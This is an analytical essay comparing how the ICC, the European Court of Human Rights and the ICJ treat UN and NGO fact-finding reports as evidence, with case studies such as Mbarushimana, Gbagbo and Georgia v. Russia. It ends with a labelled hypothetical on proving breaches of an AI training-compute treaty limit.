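The European Court of Human Rights relies on inquiry reports much more readily than the International Criminal Court (ICC) does, although both require proof "beyond reasonable doubt". The European Court decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, while the ICC tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

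### Rising standards within one criminal case

The ICC's standard of proof rises as a case proceeds. To issue an arrest warrant, its judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed a crime, the wording most UN commissions use. To send the suspect to trial, they need "substantial grounds to believe" it, which the prosecutor must show with "concrete and tangible proof" and a clear line of reasoning. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In lecture slides, Hohler (2026) quotes an ICC judgment that requires such a doubt to have a rational link to the evidence or to a gap in it, and excludes doubts that are imaginary or based on sympathy.

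UN and NGO reports become less useful at each stage:

| Stage | Standard | What reports can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | Reasonable basis to proceed | Supply much of the material |
| Arrest warrant | Reasonable grounds to believe | Support the prosecutor's early evidence |
| Confirmation of charges | Substantial grounds to believe | Describe the background and corroborate other evidence |
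| Conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | The same, or show that a leader had received warnings |

To issue an arrest warrant, the ICC's judges need reasonable grounds to believe that a particular person is criminally responsible for a crime. A commission's finding may not be enough, even if it also uses the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe", because it may establish only that an army burned a village, without showing who is criminally responsible.

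### Mbarushimana and the single report

The ICC prosecutor charged Callixte Mbarushimana, a leader of the Rwandan armed group FDLR, over attacks that its fighters had allegedly carried out in Congolese villages in 2009. His lawyers asked the court to exclude every document from Human Rights Watch. The ICC (2011) admitted the documents but held that information from anonymous hearsay has low probative value and can only corroborate other evidence.

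The judges were less strict about the background to the charges. War crimes require an armed conflict, and to establish that there was one, the judges cited reports by the UN Secretary-General, a Security Council resolution and a Human Rights Watch report. They used these sources to date the conflict almost to the day, from the arrival of Rwandan troops on 20 January 2009 to the end of a Congolese operation on 31 December. Nobody in the case disputed that there had been a conflict.

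Reports were much less successful as proof of particular attacks:

| Alleged attack | What the reports contained | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Malembe, January 2009 | One UN report described an attack | Anonymous sources and no other evidence |
| Busheke, January 2009 | Human Rights Watch reported 14 civilians killed | Anonymous sources and no other evidence |
| Miriki, February 2009 | Most reports blamed other armed groups | Witnesses did not clearly describe an FDLR attack on civilians |
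| Ruvundi, October 2009 | One UN report briefly mentioned an FDLR attack | Too little detail and no corroboration |
| Kahole, December 2009 | One UN report described nine killings in "Kalole" | Possibly a different place, and no corroboration |

These allegations failed at the confirmation stage, which requires much less proof than a conviction. The reports may have been accurate, but the prosecutor had given the judges no way to check them.

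The case as a whole failed for another reason. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Callixte Mbarushimana*, a majority of the judges found sufficient grounds to believe FDLR troops had committed war crimes, but declined to send Mbarushimana to trial because the prosecutor had not shown that he made a "significant contribution" to those crimes. Better reports on the villages would not have supplied that evidence, since survivors of an attack in Congo seldom know what someone in France did to help the attackers.

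The prosecutor's own interviews were not necessarily reliable either. Some investigators had asked leading questions and shown impatience when witnesses gave unwelcome answers, which the ICC said could significantly weaken the evidence. The judges knew this because they had the transcripts. If a UN investigator had questioned witnesses the same way, readers of a published report that only summarised the answers would probably not have known.

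### Gbagbo and the 45 incidents

Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, faced charges over violence after the 2010 election, which he had lost but refused to concede. The ICC issued a warrant for his arrest in November 2011 on the standard of reasonable grounds. To prove crimes against humanity, the prosecutor then had to show an attack on a civilian population. She relied on 45 incidents, using four as the basis of the charges against Gbagbo and the other 41 to establish the wider attack.

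In June 2013, a majority of the ICC judges found the evidence insufficient. Their *Decision adjourning the hearing on the confirmation of charges* (2013) records that the only evidence for most of the 45 incidents was anonymous hearsay from NGO reports, UN reports and press articles. Because the sources were unknown, the defence could not investigate them and the judges could not assess whether they were trustworthy.

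The Gbagbo judges also doubted that such reports could corroborate one another. They wrote that it is usually impossible to tell whether two unknown sources are independent, and that a court may not speculate about it. Defence lawyers in a Kenyan case had already raised this problem. ICC records show that one issue proposed for appeal in that case was whether NGO reports become credible "simply because they are corroborated by like evidence". The Gbagbo judges thought they normally do not, a stricter approach than the ICJ took in the Congo case to reports that agreed with one another.

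Judges know less about an anonymous source in an inquiry report than about a witness whose name the prosecutor withholds from the defence before trial. The judges know who that witness is and can expect to hear from the witness later, but they will learn nothing more about the report's source unless the prosecutor investigates.

The accounts of many incidents also lacked details that a criminal case needs. The ICC asked the prosecutor which of Gbagbo's forces had taken part in each incident and whether they had been following a plan. It also asked who had adopted that plan, at what meetings, how the fighters had learned of it, and where the opposing armed groups had been at the time. A human rights investigator who wants to establish that soldiers killed civilians may have no reason to ask most of these questions.

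The majority called reports "a useful introduction to the historical context" but said they do not usually replace the evidence needed to confirm charges. Instead of dismissing the case, it gave the prosecutor until 15 November 2013 to produce more evidence, partly because earlier rulings might have led her to think that such material would be enough. Judge Silvia Fernández de Gurmendi dissented.

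The majority was right to worry about shared sources, but its demand that the prosecutor prove each incident separately is more debatable. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 45 incidents is 70 per cent likely to have happened and the evidence for each is independent. A judge could not be sure of any single incident but could be more than 99 per cent sure that at least 20 took place, which might well amount to an attack on civilians. The calculation does not hold if many of the reports come from the same informants, which the judges could not rule out.

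The prosecutor returned with more evidence, and in June 2014 the judges confirmed the charges by majority, so the case had passed the first two standards of proof. Gbagbo's trial began in 2016. In 2019 the trial judges acquitted him by majority without asking the defence to present its case, because the prosecution's evidence was too weak. The appeal judges upheld the acquittal in 2021.

### Reports at trial

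Less than four weeks after the Gbagbo decision, other ICC judges admitted UN and NGO reports in the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, the MLC leader from the Congo case, who was charged over crimes his fighters had committed in the Central African Republic. Bemba's lawyers objected that the reports were unreliable and their authors unknown. According to International Justice Monitor's *Judges Admit NGO Reports Into Evidence Against Bemba* (2013), two of the three judges admitted material from the UN, Amnesty International, the BBC and the human rights federation FIDH, while Judge Kuniko Ozaki disagreed. The two decisions are compatible because the Bemba judges were deciding whether to admit reports, while the Gbagbo judges were deciding how much such reports proved.

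A more recent trial judgment shows how the ICC can treat records collected by an NGO. In July 2025, the court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, leaders of the Anti-Balaka militias in the Central African Republic. One charge against Yekatom was using child soldiers. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025) reports that the judges found the birth certificates and civil registry extracts of four alleged child soldiers inauthentic and unreliable. Some of the four also described events involving commanders who were already dead at the time.

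The judges then became sceptical of an NGO's lists of demobilised children and of its staff's testimony, because the staff had relied on the same paperwork to assess ages. The certificates, lists and testimony all depended on one set of documents, so they were not three independent sources of evidence. The judges discovered this because they had the documents and the defence had questioned the people involved. Judge Chung dissented, regarding the inconsistencies as minor.

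Heinze's account of how the judges assessed the evidence covers witnesses, Facebook messages, phone records and emails, but does not mention a UN inquiry report. The trial involved 174 witnesses and nearly 20,000 exhibits. The judges compared the accounts of senior insiders, ordinary fighters and victims with one another and with the documents. Heinze worries that this "holistic" approach could make it hard for the defence to see why the judges believed a particular piece of evidence. An inquiry report that weighs hundreds of interviews together without publishing them is open to the same criticism.

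The case of Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a leader of the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, shows how much evidence a prosecution may need beyond an inquiry's findings. In January 2005, the UN's Darfur commission recommended that the Security Council refer the situation to the ICC, and the Council did so two months later. The commission had helped start the process that led to the trial, but the prosecutor still had to present evidence of what Abd-Al-Rahman had personally done. The ICC convicted him on 27 counts in October 2025, after 74 witnesses had testified, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

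Prosecutors now seem to rely less on reports at the confirmation stage too. In July 2026, the ICC sent Khaled El Hishri to trial over alleged torture, murder, rape and enslavement at Mitiga Prison in Tripoli. The ICC's *Decision on confirmation of the charges* (2026) describes the statements of 63 witnesses, 47 of them former detainees, as the core of the prosecution's evidence. This evidence is close to what the Gbagbo judges had asked for.

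### Reasonable doubt in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" since the 1970s, but gives it a different meaning than criminal courts do. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), it explained that it had never intended to borrow the approach of national criminal courts, because it rules on the responsibility of states rather than individual guilt. How much evidence it needs depends on the facts, the allegation and the right at stake.

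The European Court accepts proof from "sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences", or from presumptions that the state has not rebutted. It also considers the parties' conduct. If a man enters a police station healthy and leaves injured, for example, the government has to explain the injuries, since only its officers know what happened inside.

States also have a duty to help the European Court establish the facts. If a government withholds documents without a good reason, the judges may find a breach of that duty and draw inferences against the government on the main claim. The ICJ was more hesitant to draw such inferences in the Bosnia case.

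In cases about deporting people to dangerous countries, the European Court has long used UN and NGO reports to assess the danger. It considers the author's independence and reputation, how seriously they investigated, whether their conclusions are consistent, and whether other sources support them. These criteria resemble the ICJ's test of source, process and quality, but the European Court also considers whether the author was present in the country and could report from there.

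### Georgia v. Russia (II)

Georgia and Russia fought a five-day war over South Ossetia in August 2008. A European Union fact-finding mission on the war, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, received information from both governments and reported in 2009. Georgia also sued Russia in the European Court of Human Rights, which gave judgment in January 2021.

The European Court used the EU mission's report along with material from the OSCE, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Some of its judges had also heard 33 witnesses in 2016, so the Court could compare the reports with testimony that both governments had been able to challenge. It concluded that, after the ceasefire of 12 August, South Ossetian forces had killed civilians and burned and looted houses in Georgian villages, and that Russia was responsible because it had effective control of the area.

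Georgia alleged an "administrative practice", meaning repeated violations that the authorities tolerate, so it did not have to prove who had burned each house. Inquiry reports are well suited to proving such a practice because they can document similar acts in many places and show that officials did nothing to stop them. Even with these reports, the European Court found too little evidence that Russia had violated the right to education.

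Russia refused to hand over its military's combat reports, arguing that they were state secrets. The European Court found that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate because it had not even proposed a way to provide the non-secret parts.

The European Court held by eleven votes to six that events during the five days of fighting were largely outside Russia's jurisdiction, because neither side controlled the area amid the chaos of battle. Its reasons for not extending its case law included the large number of disputed incidents and the difficulty of establishing the facts. This part of the ruling is hard to defend. A court can reject particular allegations for lack of proof, so difficulty in establishing the facts is a poor reason to leave a whole phase of a war outside the Convention.

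### Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia

The European Court took a different view of jurisdiction in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (July 2025), which covered the conflict in eastern Ukraine from 2014 and the first months of the full invasion in 2022. It held Russia responsible for attacks during active fighting as well as abuses in territory it controlled. Russia left the Convention in September 2022 and took no part in the merits stage, but the European Court could still judge events before that date.

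The judges had to satisfy themselves that the claims were well founded, because they did not treat Russia's absence as an admission. They used reports from OHCHR, the UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine and OSCE expert missions, alongside evidence from the two applicant governments. They found that Russia had engaged in a pattern of unlawful killings, torture, sexual violence and the transfer of Ukrainian children to Russia. Several independent bodies, some working inside Ukraine, had investigated many of these abuses, which made the reports stronger evidence than OHCHR's remote monitoring of Crimea. But Russia was not there to challenge how the investigators had chosen their witnesses.

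The European Court had more than inquiry reports to draw on for the destruction of Flight MH17. An international team of criminal investigators had examined the crash, and a Dutch court had convicted three men in their absence in 2022. The European Court found that someone had fired the missile deliberately, most likely mistaking the plane for a military aircraft. It did not decide whether that person was a Russian soldier or a separatist, because Russia was responsible for both. A criminal court trying one alleged member of the missile crew would have had to settle that question.

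The law a court applies can matter as much as its approach to evidence. In June 2024, the European Court found that Russia had discriminated against Crimean Tatars in Crimea. The European Convention prohibits discrimination on political as well as ethnic grounds, so the political explanation that led the ICJ to reject several of Ukraine's claims would have helped Russia much less at the European Court.

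### Why the courts differ

The difference is partly due to the questions the courts decide. A state acts through thousands of soldiers and officials, so in a human rights court a report that reliably describes a pattern of conduct may be most of what an applicant needs. A prosecutor has to connect the pattern to one person's acts and state of mind, and the case against Mbarushimana failed on that point.

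A defendant at the ICC also has a right to question the witnesses against them, because a conviction can mean decades in prison. A state that loses at the European Court of Human Rights may have to pay compensation and change its conduct, but the judgment sends nobody to prison. The European Court itself treats the two kinds of case differently. When it reviews criminal trials in national courts, it is wary of convictions that depend mainly on anonymous witnesses, and it asks whether the defence had enough safeguards to make up for not knowing who they were. But it is willing to use reports with anonymous sources against a government.

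The two courts also differ in how they can get better evidence. The ICC has a prosecutor with investigators, who can interview witnesses again and ask states to search homes or hand over intercepted calls. If the prosecutor relies on an NGO report instead, the judges may reasonably ask why there was no investigation. The European Court can question witnesses, as it did in the Georgia case, but it has no comparable investigative staff and depends heavily on what governments choose to provide, so it needs outside reports more.

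This last difference is probably the main reason the Gbagbo judges were so critical of reports that the European Court might have used. But even a criminal court with no investigators of its own would have good reason not to convict somebody on the word of people the defence could never question.

The ICJ falls between criminal and human rights courts. It judges states and has no investigators, but when a state is accused of genocide, it requires almost as much certainty as a criminal court.

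## Preparing a report that a later court can test

The ICJ has no investigators, so what its judges can check depends heavily on decisions that a commission made years earlier, often before anyone had sued. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019, little more than a year after the FFM's main report. The lawsuit was foreseeable because the Human Rights Council had created the mission with a view to "ensuring full accountability for perpetrators", as Viswanath notes in *Admitting evidence of fact-finding missions*. In December 2019, William Schabas, for Myanmar, told the judges that the case "relies entirely" on the mission's reports, according to the transcript in Eleven Myanmar. Myanmar's lawyers later argued, in a passage quoted on Hypothesis, that the FFM was not "equipped or qualified" to produce evidence for a court.

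A commission can prepare for this kind of attack, but nearly every precaution costs it time or witnesses.

### Publishing the method

A judge needs to know a commission's standard of proof, how it found and questioned witnesses, and what it counted as corroboration. It also helps to describe some of the evidence that the commission rejected and explain why, because this lets a judge see how the commission applied its own rules, which a general statement that it assessed credibility carefully would not show. Michael Becker, an international lawyer at Trinity College Dublin, made this point in a 2025 article that EJIL: Talk!'s *Holding a state responsible for genocide* (2026) lists among the materials for its discussion of the Myanmar judgment.

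A commission that investigates ten villages out of hundreds should also explain how it chose them. If it picked the places where refugees reported the worst killings, those places can't represent the region. If it took every village from which it could find three witnesses, a judge can generalise more safely, although villages with no survivors would be missing from the sample. Staker's objection that the evidence covered at most 54 of 509 places is easier to answer when investigators have explained how they chose the places.

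Explaining all this takes staff time that a commission with a few months to report may not have, and it can endanger people. Naming the NGO that introduced the witnesses helps a judge decide whether two reports are independent, but it also lets the government know whom to interrogate. A commission could describe the intermediary in general terms and keep the name in a sealed file. If it publishes nothing about its method, the respondent will give its own account. Russia told the ICJ that OHCHR's methods in Crimea were inadequate, and a judge can assess such a charge only if the investigators have explained what they did.

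### Grading each finding and separating facts from law

The ICJ was cautious about the FFM's findings because the mission's standard of proof was lower than the Court's. A commission that uses such a standard can show which of its findings have much stronger evidence behind them by stating its confidence in each one. An invented report on one village might do it like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
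|---|---|---|
| Fire destroyed the village on 30 August | Dated satellite images; 14 witnesses in three camps | Very high |
| Soldiers killed about 40 villagers | Six witnesses, two of them sisters | High for the killings, low for the number |
| A particular battalion was responsible | One witness who recognised a badge | Low |
| The army intended to destroy the community | The commission's inference from events in many villages | Legal conclusion, argued in a separate chapter |

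Grading each finding by the strength of its evidence makes a report's weak points easy to find. The government will quote the low grades, and survivors of an attack with few witnesses may feel that the commission doubted them. Judges might read too much into the high grades, since no opposing lawyer has tested those findings. But without grades, one exposed mistake can discredit a whole report, because readers can't tell which other findings have equally thin support.

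The last row of the table, unlike the others, is a legal conclusion. Most mandates call for legal conclusions, and these can help start a case. The FFM's conclusion about genocidal intent, for example, gave governments an idea of what claim they could bring. Leaving legal conclusions out would make a report less useful to victims. It is better to put them in a separate chapter, with the alternative explanations the commission considered and its reasons for rejecting them. A judge who disagrees about the law can then still use the facts. This makes the report longer and drier, however, so it may attract less attention while the abuses are still going on.

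When a report mixes findings of fact with legal conclusions, the accused state can dismiss the whole report as a verdict. Ko Ko Hlaing, who represented Myanmar, called the UN's report a "condemnation without trial", according to Impunity Watch.

Statements about motive need particular care because readers easily mistake them for observed facts. OHCHR described attacks in Crimea as retaliation for the victims' politics, and this description helped defeat Ukraine's claim of racial discrimination. A judge would want to know whether the attackers had stated this motive or the monitors had inferred it from the victims' activism.

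### Preserving originals

The chain of custody is the record of who has held an item since it was collected and what they did with it. Investigators who receive a video from a refugee should keep the original file unchanged, note who filmed it and how it reached them, and work only on copies. They can also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so a court can later check whether the file has been altered since the hash was computed, but not whether the video was genuine when it arrived.

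The original record of an interview is a recording or a signed statement in the witness's own language. An English summary has passed through an interpreter and an investigator, and a judge who has only the summary cannot tell whether "soldiers" was the witness's word or theirs. The judges in the Mbarushimana case could criticise leading questions only because they had the transcripts. Where a full statement isn't possible, someone can at least vouch for the notes. The IIMM did this by attaching investigators' declarations to the two records it shared of meetings with military defectors.

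Secure storage is expensive, and good records can endanger witnesses if they leak. A voice recording can identify a witness, and one stolen laptop could expose hundreds of people. Some witnesses will talk only if nobody records them. Commissions are also temporary, so they have to arrange for another body to take over their files. But if a commission neglects its records, a court may disregard its evidence, as the ICJ disregarded Croatia's unsigned police statements.

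### Asking for consent to disclosure

OHCHR's rules forbid a commission to pass on an account without the source's agreement, so a court may never see a perfectly preserved statement if nobody asked the witness. The interview may be the only good opportunity to ask, because the witness may later move, die or stop answering the phone. Consent need not be all or nothing. A witness could agree to any of these:

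- the commission uses the account in its public report without a name;
- the court and both governments receive the statement with identifying details blacked out;
- the judges and lawyers learn the witness's name but may not reveal it;
- somebody contacts the witness later about testifying.

Asking witnesses for permission to disclose their accounts can frighten them away. A woman with a brother still in Rakhine may talk freely until an investigator mentions that Myanmar's lawyers might read her words. Investigators therefore have to make clear that she can give her account and still refuse disclosure. They should also ask again before sharing anything, because she may be in more danger by then. They should assess the risk themselves too, as the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) does.

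If a commission never raises the subject, the respondent can complain, as Staker did, that neither it nor the judges can examine the sources. The commission also needs authority to share the information it holds. In June 2020 the Human Rights Council called on the IIMM to cooperate with the ICJ.

### The Court's own powers

The ICJ's Statute and Rules give the judges several ways to look behind a report:

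| Power | What the judges can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the parties | Ask either government for documents or explanations, and formally note a refusal | The applicant may have only the published report |
| Request to an international organisation | Ask the UN for relevant information | The UN may withhold it to protect sources |
| Enquiry or expert opinion (Article 50) | Appoint a person or body to investigate or advise | It takes time, and investigators may need access to the country |
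| Summoning witnesses | Arrange for a report's authors to answer questions | UN investigators have immunity for their official work, so the UN would probably have to agree |

An enquiry works best on a narrow physical question. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court sent naval experts to the Albanian coast, where they tested at night whether lookouts would have noticed ships laying mines. The experts concluded that the lookouts would have noticed, which helped persuade the judges that Albania must have known about the minefield. In the Myanmar case, the Court could have asked satellite specialists when each village burned and whether neighbouring Buddhist villages escaped. Court-appointed investigators would have found it much harder to establish who shot whom years later.

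### Becker's proposals

Becker observes that the ICJ is often sceptical of witness statements collected by a party, but seems to drop that scepticism when similar testimony appears in a UN report. He wants the judges to examine how investigators worked instead of relying on which institution sent them. The institution does matter to governments, which, according to the textbook *International Human Rights*, find it harder to dismiss a report as biased when it comes from an organisation to which they belong. But a judge can't tell from the institution's identity whether the interviewers asked leading questions.

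Examining methods would also help judges choose between rival inquiries. In July 2018 Myanmar set up its own Independent Commission of Enquiry, which announced the day before the ICJ's interim order of January 2020 that it had found evidence of war crimes but not genocide. If judges considered only who had created each inquiry, they would prefer the FFM to Myanmar's commission, probably rightly. Comparing the methods would let them explain why, and they could still use the commission's findings of war crimes as statements against the government's interest.

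Becker also suggests that the Court call the investigators to explain their methods, perhaps at a separate hearing. A report that passed this scrutiny could create a presumption that the respondent would have to rebut. If the respondent complained that the investigators had lacked information it held, the judges could ask for that information and draw conclusions from a refusal.

The presumption is the most contentious of these ideas. Myanmar objected at the hearings to having to disprove the FFM's reports. Just Security agreed that Myanmar had no legal burden to do so, and added that the Court would examine the reports' reliability even if Myanmar did not challenge them. Becker's proposal is fair only if the Court first examines the reports thoroughly. Otherwise a government would have to disprove the accounts of people it cannot identify.

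### Delay, danger and the pull towards prosecution

Delay is a weak objection to calling two or three investigators as witnesses, because questioning them would take days in a case that lasted seven years. It is a stronger objection to a full enquiry, and to holding any such hearing before the court makes an interim order.

The danger to witnesses is more serious, because answering questions about a commission's methods can reveal who they are. If a government's lawyer asks which camp leader introduced investigators to the witnesses of a particular massacre, the answer may be enough to identify those witnesses. Judges can refuse the question or hear the answer in closed session, but they cannot undo a mistaken disclosure, and other potential witnesses may hear of it.

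Scrutiny in court could also change what commissions do. *Limitations of Using Fact-Finding Reports in Criminal Proceedings* (Jacobs, 2020) discusses the challenges of using outside reports in criminal cases, with Myanmar as the example. One response would be to make commissions work like prosecutors, but investigators who expected cross-examination on every paragraph would probably concentrate on a few incidents with excellent witnesses. They might leave out villages whose few survivors were frightened or scattered, and lose the wide coverage that helps show a pattern. Their warnings about continuing abuses would also come later.

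Most commissions would probably do better to keep records that a specialised body can use afterwards, as the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) could use those of the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (FFM). The objections are good reasons for the judges to limit what they ask, but not to leave a commission's methods unexamined.

### What the Court did in 2026

The ICJ's approach partly matched Becker's first proposal. According to EJIL: Talk!, the court considered the FFM's standard of proof and methodology before deciding how far to rely on the reports. It also had some of the underlying evidence, since the parties had filed individual statements, and it discussed written testimony in paragraphs 89 to 96 of its judgment.

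The judges seem to have made little use of their own powers. The parties called all five witnesses and experts the IIMM lists, and the published commentary does not mention that the Court ordered an Article 50 enquiry or questioned the FFM's members. It also does not suggest that the Court adopted Becker's presumption. The Court therefore seems to have assessed the FFM's methods without asking the people who used them to explain gaps or doubtful choices.

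On the day of the judgment, Milanovic wrote that the Court's approach to fact-finding was more flexible than in the past, but two days later he found little new in its treatment of outside fact-finders. Both views can be right if the Court kept its old criteria but was more easily convinced by UN investigators now that it had no tribunal judgments to work from.

The joint dissent also accused the majority of being substantially more flexible about evidence. But by Milanovic's account, the dissenters would not have found genocidal intent even if every fact in the UN bodies' evidence had been proven. Questioning the people who wrote the FFM's findings might therefore not have changed the dissenters' votes.

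The Court may need its fact-finding powers more in the next phase. According to the IIMM, it left the amount of compensation for later and gave Myanmar two years to report on restitution and compensation. If the judges have to value losses across hundreds of destroyed villages, they could appoint experts under Article 50, as the Court did when it assessed the damage in the Congo.

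## Whether a reasonable-grounds finding about AI could serve as evidence

The inquiries in the cases so far dealt mostly with violence, and much of their evidence came from survivors. Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI training would have to estimate how much computing a developer had used, largely from machine records. No court has had to weigh such an estimate under a treaty, because no international agreement in force in early December 2026 requires anyone to halt AI training.

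So far, only companies have made promises. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the commitments that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers made in September, which bind no government. The same month, Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposed a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up the subject in their talks. In October, Salib (2026) was still considering how the United States could get China to accept a deal, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. If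 they are right, a future tribunal would at least have reports and audits to examine.

An AI trigger finding is an international body's conclusion that a training run or model has crossed the point at which an agreement requires a halt. Nobody has made one. The draft treaty described next is real, but the limit of 10^26 operations, the inquiry and the lawsuit that follow are invented.

### A draft treaty and its thresholds

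Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a full treaty that sets its limits in FLOP. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

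| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited, with the same exception |

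The ban would already have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight other proposals and lists strict limits of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

The draft treaty has several standards of proof, all vague. Inspectors may visit a suspected site on "credible information". A state may take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes, on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Neither phrase is among the 20 terms the draft defines.

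The draft also leaves disputes to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. Much of the procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take suitable disputes to the ICJ. The draft has no comparable clause, so the example below assumes one.

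### Estimating a training run

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations and lets states sue each other at the ICJ. An inquiry body learns of a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 (989 trillion in the draft treaty). The number of operations in a run is the number of chips, times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed the chips actually reach, times the length of the run in seconds.

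The inquiry body has not been inside. From what it knows, between half and all of the chips took part, they reached between 25 and 50 per cent of their top speed, and the run lasted between 30 and 100 days. The lowest and highest estimates are:

- 50,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.25 × 2.6 million seconds = 3.2 × 10^25 operations
- 100,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.50 × 8.6 million seconds = 4.3 × 10^26 operations

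The highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest. Based on these estimates, the developer may have used as little as a third of the treaty limit or more than four times the limit.

If every value within each of the three ranges is equally likely, and the three are independent, there is about a 79 per cent chance that the run passed 10^26. An ordinarily prudent person could believe on that basis that the developer broke the limit, so the inquiry body could defensibly report reasonable grounds. It could also defensibly decline, since the assumption that all values are equally likely is only a convenient guess. A judge who had to be convinced should not find a breach, because that finding would have about a one in five chance of being wrong.

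The finding would be more useful as grounds for further investigation. It seems easily strong enough to count as credible information for an inspection. It might also support an interim order to preserve the computer logs, which would barely burden an innocent developer. An order to stop the run is harder to justify because it would leave around $3 billion worth of chips idle, going by the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s.

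The ICJ would also have to choose a standard of proof. It required convincing evidence of racial discrimination in Crimea and fully conclusive evidence of genocide, and a breach of a numerical limit looks closer to the first. But under the draft treaty, anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence, which the preamble describes as a threat to all human life. A respondent could reasonably argue that this makes the accusation exceptionally grave, so the higher standard should apply. The assumption is presumably meant to make enforcement easier, but in court it could make a breach harder to prove.

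The level of the limit matters as much as the quality of the evidence. A low limit makes a breach easier to prove once inspectors have found the site. Even the lowest estimate would be 32 times the draft's limit of 10^24, so the uncertainty about chips and days would hardly matter. But much smaller sites can also break a low limit, and they are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in about three days but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26.

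### Records that would narrow the range

An inspection could replace each guess with a measurement. Each row of this table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The inquiry's original finding | 3.2 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| Power readings show that the run lasted 80 days | 8.6 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Network records show that all 100,000 chips took part | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
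| Job logs show that the chips averaged 40 per cent of top speed | 2.8 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The whole range is above the limit by the third row, so the applicant could prove a breach without seeing the job logs. This result depends on the length of the run. If the power readings had shown 40 days, the network records would have left a range from 8.6 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26, and the case would have depended on the logs.

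Power readings need to be interpreted alongside the network records because a busy chip may be training a model or answering users' questions with a finished one. Chips that train one large model together exchange data constantly, while chips that serve users usually exchange much less, so traffic inside the building helps to tell the two apart.

Investigators can also estimate the size of a training run without counting chips. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of words or word fragments it trained on, and then by six. A model with a trillion values trained on 20 trillion fragments would have taken about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If this figure agreed with the one from the hardware, it would help corroborate it, because an error in the power readings could not have caused the agreement.

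The draft treaty would require much of this material for any run above 10^22 FLOP, including the training code, the data and an advance estimate of the computation. States would also keep a register of the location, type and serial numbers of their chips and update it at least every 90 days. A developer who meant to cheat would file a false declaration or none. To detect false declarations, several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would have inspectors rerun the declared work on other chips and check whether it produces the developer's model.

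### How the estimate would fare under the courts' tests

The respondent would probably challenge the source of the information first. Scher and colleagues expect most of the information about hidden sites to come from national intelligence agencies, especially those of the United States and China. If an inquiry accused one of these countries using figures supplied by the other, the Court would have good reason to be as cautious as it was with Ugandan officers' affidavits. An agency that refused to explain how it got a figure would raise the same problem as the FFM's anonymous witnesses. Readings from instruments that both governments had inspected beforehand would be much better evidence.

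A developer's own statements can also be good evidence. If its engineers had published a paper before the dispute putting the training run at 2 × 10^26 operations, the paper would count against the developer much as General Kazini's testimony counted against Uganda. The same number in a pitch to investors would be weaker evidence, because the company stood to gain from a high figure.

An estimate of the amount of computing is easier to check than most human rights findings. If the report gives each input and its range, the Court's own experts can redo the arithmetic in an afternoon and see which input affects the result most. They could not recheck an interview with a refugee this way. But the inputs still come from meters and people, so an estimate with correct arithmetic will still be unreliable if the chip count is wrong.

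Courts prefer contemporaneous evidence, so logs and power readings made during the run would carry more weight than anything reconstructed later, and inspectors have little time to collect them. In the example, the run would pass the limit on day 24 at the fastest speed and on day 93 at the slowest. A log that only the developer controls can disappear in a second, so a copy held elsewhere, with a hash computed at the time, would be worth far more in court.

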